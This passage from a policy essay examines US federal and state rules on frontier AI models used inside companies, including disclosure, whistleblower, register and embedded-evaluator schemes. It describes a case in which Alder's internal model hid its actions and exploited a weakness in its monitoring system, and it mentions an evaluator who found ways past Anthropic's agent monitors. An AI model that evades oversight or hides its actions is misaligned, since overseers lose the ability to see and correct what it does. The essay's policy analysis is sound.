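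The bill would also treat the May theft as a critical safety incident, because the bill does not require that anyone be injured. An independent auditor would check each year whether Alder followed its framework. Alder is big enough to be a "very large frontier developer", a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For these companies, a licensed outside organization would assess whether the framework and precautions were adequate. This goes further than the Illinois audit. The June draft that preceded the bill, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), described such assessments for frontier developers generally.

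Some of the bill's wording still focuses on released models. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", and deployment means giving the model to a third party, so the changes in March might not count. The bill's list of subjects for frameworks also omits the states' separate item on risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold, but not lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

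Senators are working on their own proposals. One draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and the June House draft would have barred states for three years from targeting the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Overriding state laws matters more for internal models than for products because, in the United States, only states currently require regular reports on internal use. A federal law that replaced those requirements and focused on release could leave officials knowing less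 about internal models than they do now.

### Laws that did not wait for a scandal

Governments have tried to regulate unreleased models before, which is evidence against the claim that they notice only consumer products. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs, and the results of safety tests on those models, to the federal government. The threshold for general-purpose models was 10^26 operations, above outside estimates for every model that then existed, so officials were preparing for systems that had not yet been built.

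The order came 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, so the product's popularity probably helped to put AI on the president's agenda. But that popularity does not explain why officials wrote a rule that could apply to a company with no customers, when they could have written one for chatbots with millions of users.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order is easy to revoke, and this one had no group of users or victims who would miss it. That may be a general weakness of expert-led rules. But the 10^26 threshold survived in state law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois law uses the same figure, as do the California and New York laws.

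Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions before training the largest models, and would have restricted both release and risky uses inside the company, although no scandal involving such a model had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, reports that Newsom considered the bill broadly worded and poorly matched to actual risk.

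Critics of SB 1047 often objected to its computing threshold. They worried that a fixed number would eventually cover routine work while missing smaller, more efficient models with dangerous abilities, according to a second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The same paper finds that later state bills moved from liability towards transparency.

Experts also led the next step. In June 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of researchers working with the governor, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, traces SB 53's basic approach to that report. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Newsom signed SB 53 on September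 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have included internal-use assessments in its public disclosures, but in the compromise the legislature moved them into confidential summaries, according to the analysis of the bill. The same analysis lists three sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Advocacy groups and specialists got a law on frontier capabilities without a consumer scandal, but they had to give up much of the information outsiders would have needed to judge whether it worked.

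### Better reports from companies

The simplest way to learn more about internal models is to ask better questions. Jacob Charnock and colleagues, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, divide the answers into four categories:

| Category | What Alder might have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether the model is much better at hacking or research than the company's public models |
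| Usage | How long it works without human direction, and what share of its changes to training software an expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Which monitoring systems watch it, and whether anyone has tried to fool them |
| Governance | What it may not do, who can use it, and what happens after worrying behavior |

In Alder's case, an official who learned from these answers in March that the model could start training runs, and that experts reviewed only a fifth of its changes, would have had a reason to call the company before April. Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. The reports would also cover models already on sale if staff use them for sensitive work.

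Companies can block most of this today, since the laws require summaries and the rest is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company must list its internal models and set up a reporting process, but they do not estimate the amount. They acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check the report.

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that the proposal would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in this work. It targets what Alder's model was doing. Congress or the administration could decline to adopt it, and companies would bear the cost of tracking where AI had contributed. The proposal might be easier to pass than a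 full reporting system because it is narrower, but it would reveal less about other internal uses, such as analyzing customers' private data.

### Whistleblowers and registers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company's report is wrong. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on each complaint. Illinois's law includes a similar channel and also lets covered employees use a state hotline. The hotline looks more important than the channel because it takes complaints outside the company, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents the anonymous channel as an advance on California's law.

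California's whistleblower protection has large gaps. The legislature dropped contractors from the bill, although they can do sensitive work, as Anthropic's hacking tests showed. An Alder programmer who noticed the model hiding its actions might not qualify for protection either if risk management was not part of the job. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

Whistleblowing requires little from the state, but employees who report a problem may lose their careers. It can also fail even if no one tries to block it, because an employee has to recognize the problem and know that it matters legally. Still, it has already influenced the debate. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's incidents as grounds for binding rules.

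A register of developers shows a state whom to ask. New York will require Alder to file a statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years or when the details change. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It does not list models, so the state would know about Alder but not about the system its researchers were using.

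The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company could avoid the register by keeping the work out of the state. Otherwise it must file or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*. It must also pay a share of the office's running costs.

The register has limited value while everyone in the industry can name the main frontier developers, but it could soon become more useful. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of them will probably come from companies that regulators have never dealt with.

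### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Reports, registers and hotlines depend on what someone chooses to tell the state, while evaluators who work inside a company can look for themselves. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

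Evaluators with this kind of access can find problems that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. An evaluator at Alder might have found the weakness in its monitoring system before the model used it in April.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work on site, but examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR has only the access that Anthropic grants. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its earlier redactions from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed show how much a company can withhold without a veto. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

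The largest demand these arrangements make is probably on evaluators' time. Few people have the skills for this work, and METR is already involved with both companies. The arrangements also leave out developers that have not invited evaluators. For these reasons, they are better as a model for future law than as a substitute for it.

### Secrets, security and the burden on research

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. If Alder suddenly used more computing power for internal work, competitors could infer that it had a new model and might hurry their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle confidential information this way.

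California and New York have adopted only the confidentiality half of that arrangement. Confidentiality should make it safe for companies to hand over detailed evidence, but the states ask for summaries. If the documents will stay secret, protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for leaving out the test results.

Security is a more serious objection. A government office that held detailed accounts of every developer's safeguards would be an obvious target for spies. New York requires its office to limit access to authorized staff, but the office will need money and skill to do so. Charnock and colleagues would separate information about how a company trains a model to behave, which is fairly safe to share, from details of the monitoring systems that an attacker or a deceptive model could exploit. Evaluators could inspect those details on the company's premises, so the state would never need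 a copy.

Secrecy does not make a company secure, however. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from protecting internal models properly, because measures such as keeping them off internet-connected computers are expensive and slow the work. Alder's secrecy did not stop the thieves in May, and under the New York law it could also have kept officials from learning about the theft.

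A rule that covered every experiment would waste researchers' time and could discourage useful work. The state laws avoid much of this burden by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports requiring transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

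The September coalition wants not only transparency but also independent examination of models before internal and external deployment. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new regulation but finds checking a model before it helps build its successor more practical than banning self-improving AI. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

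The FRONTIER Act offers a partial answer, with government minimum standards for the frameworks and licensed outsiders to judge the largest developers. The delay from an outside examination might be tolerable. Anthropic's own review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use took 24 hours, although an outside one would probably take longer. A company could also let a few researchers use a new model with limited permissions during the examination. For that, the law would have to define how much use is "extensive".
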